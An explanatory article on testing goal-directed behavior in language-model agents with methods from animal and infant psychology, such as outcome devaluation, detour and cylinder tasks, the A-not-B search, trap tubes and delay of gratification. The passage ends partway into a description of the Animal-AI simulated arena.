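# Animal and Infant Tests of Goal-Directed Behavior Applied to Language-Model Agents

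## How to test for a goal without asking about it

Animals and human infants cannot describe what they are trying to do, so psychologists have to infer from their behavior whether they are acting for a goal. Over more than a century, psychologists have developed experiments for this, using mazes, hidden objects, puzzle boxes and levers that release food. In recent years, researchers have adapted these experiments for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word of text from a very large body of human writing, and current models can also run software, read images and act over many steps.

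A language model can give a convincing answer about its goals whether or not anything like a goal guides its behavior, because human writing is full of people explaining what they want and why. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a published study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher on a clinical anxiety questionnaire after reading a story about a traumatic event, and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber gave the same texts to three models from other companies and asked what a person who had read them would score. The three models predicted the direction and size of both changes. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish an anxious state from a good guess about what an anxious person would write. Questions about goals have the same problem, and methods developed for subjects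 that cannot talk partly avoid it.

### What makes an action goal-directed

An action is goal-directed when an agent performs it because the agent expects it to bring about an outcome and currently values that outcome. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued for this standard in 1990 and defended it against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). There they asked for experimental evidence that an action rests on "the rational interaction of an instrumental belief and a desire", where an instrumental belief is a belief that doing one thing causes another.

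Researchers usually contrast goal-directed action with habit, in which a familiar situation triggers an action regardless of what its outcome is now worth. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes two ways to tell which of these is at work when a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter can deliver the pellets just as often without a press, so that pressing no longer causes anything. Or, in a method called outcome devaluation, the experimenter can make the pellets unpalatable and then test whether the rat still presses when no food is coming. A rat that presses to get the pellets will press less in both cases, while a rat that presses from habit will carry on.

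A little arithmetic shows why these two changes are the right ones. In simplified form, a goal-directed agent works out the value of an action *a* as

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action produces outcome *o*, U(*o*) is what that outcome is worth now, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes. P is the belief and U is the desire. When the pellets turn disgusting, U drops and V drops with it, before the rat has pressed the lever again. A habit works more like a single stored number that past rewards pushed up. Nothing in that number records which outcome the rewards were, so it stays high until new experience wears it down. Dolan and Dayan connect the two patterns with two methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with learning from reward: "model-based" methods, which plan with a learned map of what leads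 to what, and "model-free" methods, which only store how well actions have paid. The match is not settled. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that some recent accounts trace habits to sheer repetition, and that one and the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both together.

### Why reaching the reward proves little

A dog gets up at six every evening, walks to the kitchen and finds a full bowl. It may want the food and know where to get it. It may also be acting out of habit at that hour, reacting by reflex to the smell of meat, or following a cue, such as its owner standing up and glancing toward the kitchen. Or it may wander through the kitchen so often that it finds the bowl by chance. Watching for another month won't help much, because the dog could end up at the bowl under any of these explanations. The owner would learn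 more by changing something, such as feeding the dog until it is full at half past five, or leaving the house and letting a timer fill the bowl. If the dog still walks to the kitchen on a full stomach, hunger for the food is no longer a good explanation.

Heyes and Dickinson gave a general reason for this. Evolution fits animals to their usual surroundings, so behavior with no belief or desire behind it also looks sensible there, and only an unusual situation distinguishes it from behavior that has them. Their example is a pigeon that pecked at a small light because the light had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. A pigeon pecking in order to eat should learn to stop and not start again. This one stopped, and the food returned, but then the light signaled food again and the bird resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty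 trials.

In the 1900s, a horse known as Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems, but his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the answers. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) treats Hans as a warning for AI research, where image-recognition systems have seemed human-like while relying mostly on surface textures and patterns. A language model's success can also be misleading. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studied one model in one software set-up, concluded that an agent can reach its goal without finding the correct rule for reaching it.

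### What a control condition does

A control condition repeats a test with one feature changed, to rule out another explanation of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes crows that drop nuts onto roads and eat the cracked ones. The birds may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may just be dropping nuts from a height, as crows did before there were cars. A researcher can compare how often they drop nuts when a car is approaching and when the road is empty, while allowing for the season, the time of day and the distance to the nearest nut tree. If the cars make no difference, the crows' behavior no longer supports the claim that they use cars as nutcrackers.

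The same logic applies to language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model through small mazes drawn in text. Some mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It might have favored that side of the maze anyway, so they also ran it on identical mazes without the key. Its paths differed substantially between the two versions, which they attributed to the key. Some of the difference could be noise, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and two runs on the same maze can diverge. But in other mazes with an equally useless key, three-quarters of the model's wrong moves went toward it, which makes the key a likelier cause.

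An experimenter can also copy a model exactly, give only one copy a certain history, and run both many times, which is a control that no animal laboratory has. As Schulz and Scheuber point out, any reliable difference between the copies must come from that history, though the comparison does not show which part of the history caused it.

A negative result also needs controls, because an animal can have a goal and still fail the test. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of hungry rats that perform an action to earn a sugar solution and are then made thirsty instead. The rats adjust how they act only if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they have had no chance to learn what the solution is worth in that state, so a researcher who saw no change would be wrong to conclude that no goal is involved. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns more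 broadly that it is not straightforward to demonstrate that an action is a habit. A language-model agent may also have a goal but lack the skill to reach it.

Many different mechanisms can produce a correct choice, so some researchers want less attention to whether a subject passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alex Taylor and colleagues propose "signature testing", which records the whole pattern of errors, limits and biases, because far fewer mechanisms will produce the same mistakes in the same places.

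### How a language model becomes an agent

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it receives observations, chooses actions and sees their results. The loop lets it attempt tasks that a single reply can't complete, such as running a maze. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine standard rodent experiments into text for such an agent. The software draws the maze as a grid of characters and sends it to the model with general instructions. The model replies with up to eight moves (go forward, turn left, turn right or stay put) and can add a note to itself of up to 500 characters. The software carries out the moves, works out any reward, and sends back the redrawn grid, the note and a short record of recent steps so the model can choose its next moves.

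The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and action format. Small choices in the harness can greatly change a model's score. In Bugaud's tests, the same model averaged 57% success when the harness kept only the latest step of its history, and 20% when it asked for up to sixteen moves at a time. Each setting got only fifteen trials per task, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap is wide enough to support Bugaud's conclusion that such scores reflect both the model and its interface. The harness also supplies the kind of motive that hunger gives a rat in a maze. Bugaud's instructions told the model that its only goal was to collect as much reward as possible.

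An agent of this kind can improve during a test as its input text grows to include a record of earlier trials. If the record shows that the left lever gave a reward and the right lever did not, the model becomes more likely to choose left. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any given text, and most of these experiments leave them fixed. A change in behavior caused by text in the input, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The model loses what it learned this way if the record is deleted, whereas a rat retains what it learned after the test.

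Unlike an animal, a language model can also do well on a test by recognizing it from text. Its training text may contain the very experiment it faces, along with the correct response and the reason for it.

### From animal common sense to language models

The case for giving animal tests to AI systems predates language-model agents and was made for a different kind of system. *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals* (Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "The falling rock smashed the bottle". To understand this sentence, a reader needs to understand objects, motion through space, and causation. Many animals show some grasp of these without language. The paper concludes that this grasp is the foundation of human common sense and of language itself. AI researchers had mostly tested common sense with sentences, so their tests skipped this foundation.

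Until the mid-2010s, researchers had few AI systems to which they could give animal tests. A voice assistant such as Siri has no body to put in a maze and no needs that would make it move. Deep reinforcement learning then produced neural networks that learn by trial and error, from camera-like images, to collect reward in a simulated world. In the Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena for animal tests, such an agent can move, meet obstacles and "eat" green spheres that stand in for food.

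Shanahan and colleagues argued that a good score on tasks an agent has trained on counts for very little. They drew on an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a clear tube by moving a stick in the right direction. Moving it the wrong way dropped the food into a trap. Once the birds had learned one tube, the experimenters gave them tubes with the same working parts in a new arrangement. A bird that had only memorized a successful movement should fail, but some birds succeeded within a few trials. Shanahan and colleagues held that an AI agent should likewise have to solve an unfamiliar version immediately or almost immediately, with no further training.

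In a 2020 article, Lucy Cheke and her colleagues doubted that systems trained only on text would get far. GPT-3, then among the most powerful language models, struggled with inferences that people find easy, and they thought the lack of contact with a world might be a permanent barrier. Models can now take images as input, and harnesses let them act and see the results, so experimenters can test that doubt. By 2025, Cheke, Voudouris and colleagues were arguing that language models belong among the subjects of comparative cognition. They worried that tests could underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. A model may look bad at adding large numbers partly because it receives text in multi-character chunks, which split long numbers awkwardly, and its arithmetic improves greatly when researchers reduce that problem. A human-style test would have missed the ability, and a careless one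 would have credited the horse Clever Hans with mathematics.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on models test different parts of the definition. Simulated 3D worlds are closest to the original animal experiments and can show whether an agent copes with an unfamiliar layout, though an agent may fail there because it sees or steers badly. Text grids remove most of the difficulty of seeing and steering. When reward is the only guide, they can show whether an agent discovers which actions are rewarded, but something like a habit could also explain that result. Tests that use pictures and questions measure knowledge but not action, so a model may pick out the stick that would reach the food and yet never use it when it has to act.

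Changing the rules partway through an experiment tests whether an agent acts on a belief about what its action causes. If the action stops causing the outcome, an agent that acted on that causal link should change course, while one that merely repeats what worked should persist for a while. Changing the goal or its value tests whether the agent acts on a desire for the outcome. This is the more direct of the two tests because the route to the old outcome can stay the same. Choices between a small reward now and a larger one later measure how much the agent values a distant outcome relative to a near one. They show that a goal guides behavior over time only if the agent must keep waiting while the smaller reward remains available.

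The remaining kind of evidence comes from inside the model. Arghal and colleagues trained small decoding programs on their model's internal activity and recovered the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. This shows that the information is present, but to show that the agent uses it, an experimenter has to alter the activity and see whether the action changes. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate the value of such interventions with research on learned helplessness, in which animals that could not escape electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. For decades two explanations fit the behavior equally well: the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity was the default and animals with control learned to overcome it. Then experimenters silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats that were turning a wheel to end their shocks. The rats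 still learned to turn the wheel, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation predicted.

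## The original experiments on animals and infants

Most of the tests researchers have adapted for language models come from one of five designs. Animals or infants had to find a way around a barrier, search for a hidden toy, solve a tool puzzle, wait for a better reward, or decide whether to keep pressing a lever after the reward lost its appeal. Each design yields a simple score, such as the share of correct reaches or the number of seconds a child waited, but psychologists have argued for decades about what those scores measure.

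### Detours and transparent cylinders

In 1901 Leonard Hobhouse described dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to go around by the door to reach him. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler later put wire fences between food and chimpanzees, dogs and chickens. The chimpanzees and dogs usually found the way around, while the chickens often tried to go straight through. Even a dog could fail when the food lay directly behind the fence, where it kept pushing against the wire (*Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*). *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) counts at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species.

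In a detour task, the subject can get a visible reward only by first moving or reaching away from it. An animal that heads for any food it can see will get stuck at the barrier. But an animal can also get around the barrier by luck. After bumping into it a few times, the animal may give up, wander off, reach the end of the barrier and see the food again. Köhler thought the animal's path would distinguish the two cases, because an animal that had worked out the route would travel it in one smooth run, without first zigzagging in front of the barrier.

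Other experimenters added wrong turns to make success by luck less likely. In one box, a chick saw its goal through a barrier, then had to turn away and choose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Many researchers took the chicks' success as a sign that they remembered where the goal was. Roboticists then ran robots with no internal map through a copy of the box, and 22 of 24 chose a correct compartment, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows the task doesn't require a memory of the goal's position, but doesn't show how chicks solve it.

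The cylinder task is a smaller version of the detour task that suits many species. Food sits in the middle of a tube that is open at both ends. The subject first learns to reach in through an end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then replaces it with a transparent tube of the same shape and records whether the subject still goes to the end or bumps into the wall in front of the food. The opaque tube is the control, since a subject that has mastered it knows where the opening is and can physically use it. Researchers therefore usually attribute a later failure to weak inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a strong or practised response that is now wrong. Consistent with this, cats, dogs, mice, chickens and human infants have all done better with opaque barriers than with nearly identical transparent ones. Several species also find the detour easier when the food is farther away,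 as one would expect if the sight of it draws them forward.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a comparison of 567 animals from 36 species. Great apes did best on the cylinder task, and species with larger brains tended to score higher. Researchers soon found exceptions. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports ape-like scores in three birds with far smaller brains. Parrots did poorly, although their forebrains, like those of these birds, are rich in neurons.

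Training on an opaque tube can't teach an animal that transparent things are solid. Wild animals rarely meet a transparent barrier, whereas captive apes often see the people who test them through one. In *Do detour tasks provide accurate assays of inhibitory control?*, van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018) raised pheasants under identical conditions and analyzed the 81 birds that completed every test. Some did the cylinder task before one with an upright transparent barrier, and the rest did the reverse. Birds on their second task pecked at the transparent wall less and got the food sooner than birds given the same apparatus first, presumably because they had learned something general about transparent obstacles. The experienced birds were also quicker to eat a free mealworm in front of the apparatus, so part of the gain may come from being more at ease in the test arena.

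The same experiment gives other reasons to doubt that the cylinder measures one ability. How often a bird pecked at the cylinder hardly predicted how often it pecked at the barrier (the correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). More persistent birds, which pecked more at mealworms sealed under a clear dish, also pecked more at both the cylinder and the barrier. A bird may therefore score badly because it is determined to get the worm, even if its self-restraint is normal.

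Practising a movement may also raise an animal's score on the cylinder task. van Horik, Beardsworth and colleagues (2019), in *Response learning confounds assays of inhibitory control on detour tasks*, tested 62 pheasants on the task before and after ten trials with a transparent barrier. The barrier stayed in one place for some birds, so the same turn always worked, and switched sides from trial to trial for the others. The birds with the fixed barrier improved more on the cylinder task. Both groups had the same number of barrier trials, so familiarity with transparent material doesn't explain the difference, but a practised movement probably does.

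A practised movement can also persist when it no longer makes sense. More than a century ago, Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had taken a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. A chicken may make its first correct detour to get food and its eightieth out of habit, even though the two look the same.

Brain lesions in marmosets show that the same failure can also have different causes, which a single success rate would not distinguish. Monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, did badly with a transparent box but recovered after long practice with an opaque one. Monkeys with damage farther to the side of the frontal lobe learned to solve the opaque box but could not apply the solution to the transparent one. Kabadayi and colleagues take this as evidence that the task requires both suppressing a reach and recognizing that the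 two boxes work in the same way.

### Searching where the toy was last time

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget hid a toy at one place, A, and let an infant find it there. He then hid it at a second place, B, while the infant watched, and the infant reached for A again. Piaget concluded from this mistake, known as the A-not-B error, that the infant did not yet fully understand that objects exist independently of its own actions. He also saw the search itself as an early sign of intention, because an infant that lifts a cover to get a toy does one thing in order to do another.

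The psychologist Adele Diamond tested 25 infants on this task every two weeks, from the age at which they first reached for a hidden object until they were a year old. *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task* (Diamond and Goldman-Rakic, 1989) describes a table with two wells 27.5 centimeters apart, each under an identical cloth. After the experimenter hid the toy and covered both wells, a parent held the infant's arms for a few seconds while the experimenter called out and counted aloud to make the infant look up. These precautions were needed because an infant who kept leaning toward or staring at the correct well could find the toy without remembering where it was hidden.

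At 7.5 to 9 months, infants made the error after a delay of two to five seconds. By 12 months, the delay had to be longer than ten seconds. With no delay, even the younger infants found the toy at B, which rules out the simplest explanations, such as that infants can't lift the cloth or think a covered toy has vanished. To rule out guessing, which would produce mistakes equally often on every kind of trial, experimenters count the A-not-B error only when the mistakes cluster after the toy has changed sides.

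Diamond explained the result as a conflict between short-term recall of where the toy is and a conditioned tendency to repeat a reach that has been rewarded. Recall weakens as the delay grows. To look for the brain region involved, she and Patricia Goldman-Rakic gave the task to ten adult rhesus monkeys. The four without a dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, made the infants' error at delays of two to five seconds. Three monkeys with damage to the parietal cortex, farther back, and three that had had no surgery succeeded at delays of up to ten seconds. The parietal group's success shows that brain damage in general doesn't produce the error. The groups were very small, however, and an infant and an injured monkey can make the same mistake for different reasons.

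Memory alone can't explain the A-not-B error. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, cite earlier evidence that infants make the error even when the toy is in full view at B.

Linda Smith and Esther Thelen located the problem in the planning of the reach itself. In their model, which Smith (2005), in *Cognition as a dynamic system*, sets out, a plan to reach is activity that builds up at one location or the other. Three things feed it:

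- The two covers keep a low level of activity going at both places.
- Hiding the toy adds a strong burst at the hiding place, which then fades.
- Every earlier reach leaves a memory trace, so the trials at A add more and more activity there.

On the B trial, the burst at B is strongest at first, so an infant who can reach immediately reaches for B. During the delay the burst fades until the traces at A are stronger, and the infant reaches for A.

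In the model, those traces are memories of moving an arm from a particular bodily position, so a change in the infant's body should make them less relevant. Smith and colleagues sat infants down for the A trials and stood them up for the B trial, and even 8- and 10-month-olds then searched correctly. Other kinds of distraction did not have this effect, so interruption alone is an unlikely explanation. Adding or removing wrist weights between the A and B trials also eliminated the error. Some of this work was still in preparation when Smith described it. It is hard to see why a change in wrist weight should help an infant who doesn't understand hidden objects. The effect fits Diamond's account better, since a change in the body might weaken the tendency to repeat the old reach. In *Looking closely at infants*, Diamond argued that the error is very robust and that many changes that make the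 task easier only alter the delay needed to produce it or how often infants repeat it.

The experimenter's behavior may also contribute to the error. Adults who hide toys from infants usually make eye contact, smile and talk in a singsong voice. József Topál and colleagues suspected that infants take this as a lesson, such as "toys like this belong at A". In *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation* (2008), 81% of 10-month-olds made the error when the experimenter behaved in the usual way. The rate was 48% when the experimenter sat sideways and didn't communicate, and 41% when a curtain hid the experimenter completely.

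However, an infant who reaches at random between two hiding places will be wrong about half the time. Dunn and Bremner therefore argue that the silent experimenter may only have distracted or upset the infants. Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, offer a third explanation. Their simulations reproduced the results by assuming that infants store the toy's location more weakly when an adult is engaging them socially, without assuming that infants take the hiding as a lesson.

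To separate real improvement from guessing, Dunn and Bremner kept the friendly experimenter and changed only where she looked. They divided 48 nine-month-olds into three equal groups and counted how many times each infant searched wrongly before finding the toy at B. Infants averaged 2.75 errors when the experimenter looked at the middle of the table and 1.31 when she looked at B. They averaged 3.0 when she looked at A, which is only slightly worse than the middle, perhaps because the usual error rate leaves little room to do worse. The benefit of looking at B was modest on the first B trial, where 10 of 16 infants still reached for A, compared with 13 of 16 in the standard version. The experimenter's behavior clearly matters, but it can't be the only cause of the errors if most infants make them while she is looking at the correct location.

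The disagreement over guessing also arises in animal tests. In the version that MacLean and colleagues used, an animal first learned that food was always under one cup in a row of three, then watched the experimenter move it to another. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalyzed the scores and found that only monkeys and apes did better than the one in three expected from guessing. If the other animals ignored the middle cup, however, guessing would make them right half the time, and their scores would instead suggest that they were returning to the old cup. Repeating a response after it has stopped working is called perseveration. The comparison also includes few species outside the primates, with only three birds and one rodent.

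Some animals may fail the A-not-B task because they don't notice where the object is hidden. New Caledonian crows did better after training to watch the experimenter's hand. Social interaction also matters for dogs. *Social Interaction with an "Unidentified Moving Object" Elicits A-Not-B Error* reports that dogs make the error after interacting with a moving object that is neither a human nor a dog.

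### Cloths, strings and trap tubes

In a means-end task, one action is needed only because it makes the goal reachable. In the simplest version for infants, a toy sits out of reach on the far end of a cloth, and the infant has to pull the cloth to bring it closer. Infants also enjoy pulling cloths, so a successful pull is weak evidence that the infant was trying to get the toy. As a control, experimenters put the toy beside the cloth, where pulling doesn't bring it closer. An infant who pulls just as eagerly in both cases is probably playing with the cloth.

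In string-pulling tests, birds and mammals must pull a string to get food that hangs or lies at its end. Experimenters often offer two strings, only one of which is tied to food, and sometimes cross them so that pulling the end nearest the food is a mistake. Even a correct choice leaves doubt about what the animal understood, because each pull visibly moves the food closer. That movement may be rewarding enough to keep the animal pulling, even if its first pull was an accident. Experimenters can remove this feedback by hiding the food's movement from the animal.

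Elisabetta Visalberghi and colleagues devised the trap tube for capuchin monkeys. A monkey had to push food out of the tube with a stick without losing it in a trap below the middle, so the task required avoiding a mistake as well as using a tool. The rooks described earlier faced a modified version.

In the original layout, a monkey could succeed by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes how experimenters removed this shortcut for chimpanzees by placing the food in the middle and the trap to one side. A chimpanzee could still succeed by following the rule "push away from the trap", so they also turned the trap upside down, which let the food slide past it safely in either direction. The chimpanzees tended to keep pushing the food away from the trap, as though the trap still worked.

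This result shows that the earlier successes may have come from a simple rule about which way to push, but not that the chimpanzees failed to understand traps. Pushing away from a harmless trap gets the food out just as well, so an animal that understood traps would have no reason to change. A better control makes the simple rule counterproductive or useless. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience* describes a tube for pet dogs with a working trap on one side and a similar-looking, non-working trap on the other. The dogs tilted the tube by a handle to make the food roll out, and the correct side varied over 50 trials. A dog can't choose a side just by avoiding the trap, because there is one on each side. Fifty trials are still enough for a dog to learn by trial and error which shape to avoid, so a new pair of traps, like the rooks' rearranged tubes, would be a stronger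 test.

Changes that leave a test's physics the same can greatly affect the results. Great apes did better with a wider tube that gave them more freedom in how to use the stick, and *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* notes that letting animals pull the food instead of pushing it has made large differences. Parrots have failed most trap-tube tests. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a test meant to be fairer to them, with a flat table instead of a tube, wire mesh instead of transparent walls, and no tool. Its designers worried that habits such as always choosing the left side could hide what the birds understood. The dog study found that inhibitory control appeared to affect success on physical puzzles while long experience with objects did not, so a dog may know which way to tip the tube but impulsively move the wrong way.

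Few species can use a stick well enough for the trap tube, which has encouraged researchers to look for other tests of causal understanding. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* tested New Caledonian crows with a task named after the fable in which a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. To reach food, a crow can drop objects into a tube where they raise the water quickly or one where they raise it slowly. The crows originally had 12 objects, enough to get the food from either tube if they kept going, so a crow with no preference could earn the same reward as one that understood the problem. A later version gave them four, which was enough only if they put them all in the better tube.

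### Waiting for a larger reward

In the late 1960s Walter Mischel and his colleagues at Stanford University began the experiments now known as the marshmallow test. A preschool child chose the treat they preferred from two options, such as one marshmallow or two. The experimenter then left the room. The child could wait for the experimenter to return and get the preferred treat, or ring a bell at any time to call the experimenter back and get the other one. The researchers scored each child by how long they waited.

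Delay of gratification means continuing to wait for a larger reward while a smaller one stays available. This is harder for a child than making a single choice at the start, because the child can change their mind at any moment. Mischel's group varied the conditions and found that children waited much longer when they couldn't see the treats or when they thought about something else. The conditions involved similar children and similar rewards, so the difference must come from how the situation directed the children's attention. A child who waits only a short time may want the larger treat just as much as one who waits longer, but not know how to stop looking at the smaller one.

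The studies became famous because children who waited longer went on to do better at school and, according to their parents, cope better as teenagers. In 2018 Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan examined a larger group of children from more varied homes. They found a weaker link between waiting and later achievement, and it shrank much further once they allowed for the children's family background and early abilities. The test may still measure something real about how a four-year-old behaves in that situation, but it predicts the child's future poorly.

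Distrust is another explanation for a short wait. Before the marshmallow test began, Celeste Kidd and colleagues had an adult promise children better art supplies. The adult kept the promise to half the children and returned to the other half with only an apology. The children who had been let down waited a much shorter time for the second marshmallow. In the earlier notation, U did not change, because the treats were worth the same to both groups, but the broken promise lowered P, the probability that waiting would produce them. Eating the marshmallow early can be a sensible choice for a child who doubts that a second one is coming.

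Experimenters can't tell animals that waiting will earn them more food, so they have to let them see the reward grow. In an accumulation task, the experimenter places pieces of food one at a time within a chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzee may take the pile whenever it likes, but no more food arrives once it does. To get more, it has to hold back after every piece as the pile grows more tempting. An animal that isn't hungry or is slow to reach for food will also leave the pile alone, so a useful comparison is a pile that never grows, which an animal waiting for more should take at once.

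Waiting and detour tasks can produce opposite results for the same species, even though both seem to test self-restraint. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* places parrots with great apes and the crow family among the animals that tolerate the longest delays for a better reward, but parrots do poorly on the cylinder task. One possible reason is that an animal that reaches wrongly toward the cylinder can correct itself and still get the food, whereas in a waiting task the first grab settles the outcome. *The comparative science of "self-control"* rejects the use of MacLean's cylinder and A-not-B scores as evidence about how self-control evolved, because neither task makes an animal give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

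### Pressing a lever for food that has lost its value

Around 1980, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used outcome devaluation to test rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, they let rats eat the pellets and then gave them an injection that made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed it less, even though they had never pressed it and received a pellet they disliked.

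The final test must be run without pellets. If pressing still delivered them, even a rat pressing out of habit would taste one, dislike it and gradually stop, so a decline in pressing would not rule out habit. Without pellets, the first few minutes of pressing show what the rat already knew when the test began.

A second control checks whether rats press less only because they are ill, full or upset. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a version in which rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing a lever and received equal amounts of another kind for free. Each rat took the test twice, once after the experimenters had devalued the earned pellet and once after they had devalued the free one. General sickness or fullness should reduce pressing in both tests. Only a rat that connects the lever with a particular pellet should press less when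 the earned pellet is devalued but not when the free one is. Experimenters also need to offer the devalued food directly, because if a rat still eats it readily, they have no reason to expect the rat to press less.

Adams also found that the result depends on the amount of training. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, moderately trained rats press less once the food has been devalued, while rats trained for much longer keep pressing. An action that began as a way of getting food seems to have become a habit, although the pressing itself looks the same.

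Later experiments suggest that the number of training sessions does not by itself determine whether an animal stays sensitive to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed for alcohol still pressed less after drinking their fill of it, even after at least 100 training sessions. Some rats became less sensitive to devaluation over time and others became more so. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that 13 rats trained with a lever that slid into the cage at the start of each trial were sensitive after one session but rapidly lost that sensitivity. The lever's arrival may trigger a habit.

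The reward schedule also matters. Under a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. Under an interval schedule, food becomes available after an unpredictable time, and extra presses bring very little more. The rats in the alcohol study worked on a ratio schedule, which may help explain why their pressing stayed sensitive for so long. Researchers who want to produce habits usually choose interval schedules, as *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* does in its habit experiment.

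*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports a form of learning in which rats are insensitive to devaluation from the beginning, rather than only after long practice. The rats had an hour of free access to their training food, which devalued it, or to ordinary chow for comparison. They were then tested for three minutes with a lever that delivered no food. In another test, they could choose between the familiar lever and one they had never used, and their pressing was not specific to the familiar one. These rats may not yet have learned which action produces the food, in which case they have no belief about the lever that devaluation could affect. A heavily trained rat may have learned this but stopped using the knowledge. Devaluation alone gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the second lever or a test earlier in training.

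The cocaine study shows that the amount of pressing reveals little about whether a rat is pressing out of habit. Its two groups of 11 rats learned to press the lever equally well. On the last day of training, the rats with a history of cocaine averaged 308 presses and the others 394, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The devaluation test then showed that the rats with a history of cocaine were pressing out of habit and the others were not.

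## Experiments in a simulated 3D arena

The Animal-AI environment is a video game that provides the simulated body, food and laboratory a researcher needs to give software a detour task. Its designers built 900 tasks for it, most of them modeled on animal experiments.

### The arena and its tasks

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced square arena, 40 units on each side. The agent is a ball one unit across. It can move forward or backward, turn on the spot six degrees at a time, climb ramps and push loose objects, but it can't jump or pick anything up. It receives a reading of its own speed and images from a single camera. An experimenter can add ramps, tunnels, boxes and opaque or transparent walls, and can switch off the lights, which turns the camera image black.

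Colored spheres stand in for food. A green sphere adds to the score and ends the task, while a yellow one adds to the score and lets the agent go on to collect others. Touching a red sphere or a red patch of floor costs points and ends the task. On orange patches the score drains faster. Larger spheres count for more, and time costs points too. If a task allows *T* steps, then after *t* steps, leaving the colored patches aside,

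score = value of the spheres touched so far − *t*/*T*.

An agent that touches nothing finishes with a score of −1. Each task also has a pass mark. An agent generally passes if it collects as much food as the time limit allows (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*).

The testbed consists of 300 tasks in three slightly different versions each. They form ten levels of 90, in roughly increasing order of difficulty.

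| Level | What the agent has to do | Related animal tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach food in an open arena | None, since animals can already do this |
| 2 | Choose the better of several rewards | Y-shaped mazes, waiting tasks |
| 3 | Get around walls or over ramps | Detour and cylinder tasks |
| 4 | Reach food without touching harmful areas | Variants of Y-shaped mazes |
| 5 | Work out where unseen food must be, or knock food off a support | Mazes with several arms |
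| 6 | Solve earlier tasks with new colors or shapes | Control conditions |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | Mazes in the dark |
| 8 | Find food that has moved out of sight | Hidden-object tasks |
| 9 | Choose the larger number of rewards | Counting tasks |
| 10 | Use objects to get food that is out of reach | Trap tubes, string-pulling |

Beyret and colleagues let developers train agents in the arena with all of its objects, because they couldn't assume that an agent would know how to steer or would seek the spheres. The easiest tasks check for these basic skills. The researchers kept the test layouts secret until their competition was over, because success that comes from practice on one layout can look like a general skill.

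Two agents that used the same learning method illustrate the problem. One trained only on mazes laid out two by two, and it solved 99% of mazes of that type but only 41% of circular ones. The other trained among randomly placed walls, without ever seeing a maze, and it solved 64% of the two-by-two mazes and 39% of the circular ones. The first agent's lead shrank from 35 percentage points to 2 on the layout that was new to both.

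### A detour and a hidden reward

In one of the detour tasks, a transparent barrier stands between the agent and a green sphere straight ahead. An agent that drives at the sphere gets stuck while its score falls. To reach the sphere, the agent has to go around the end of the barrier.

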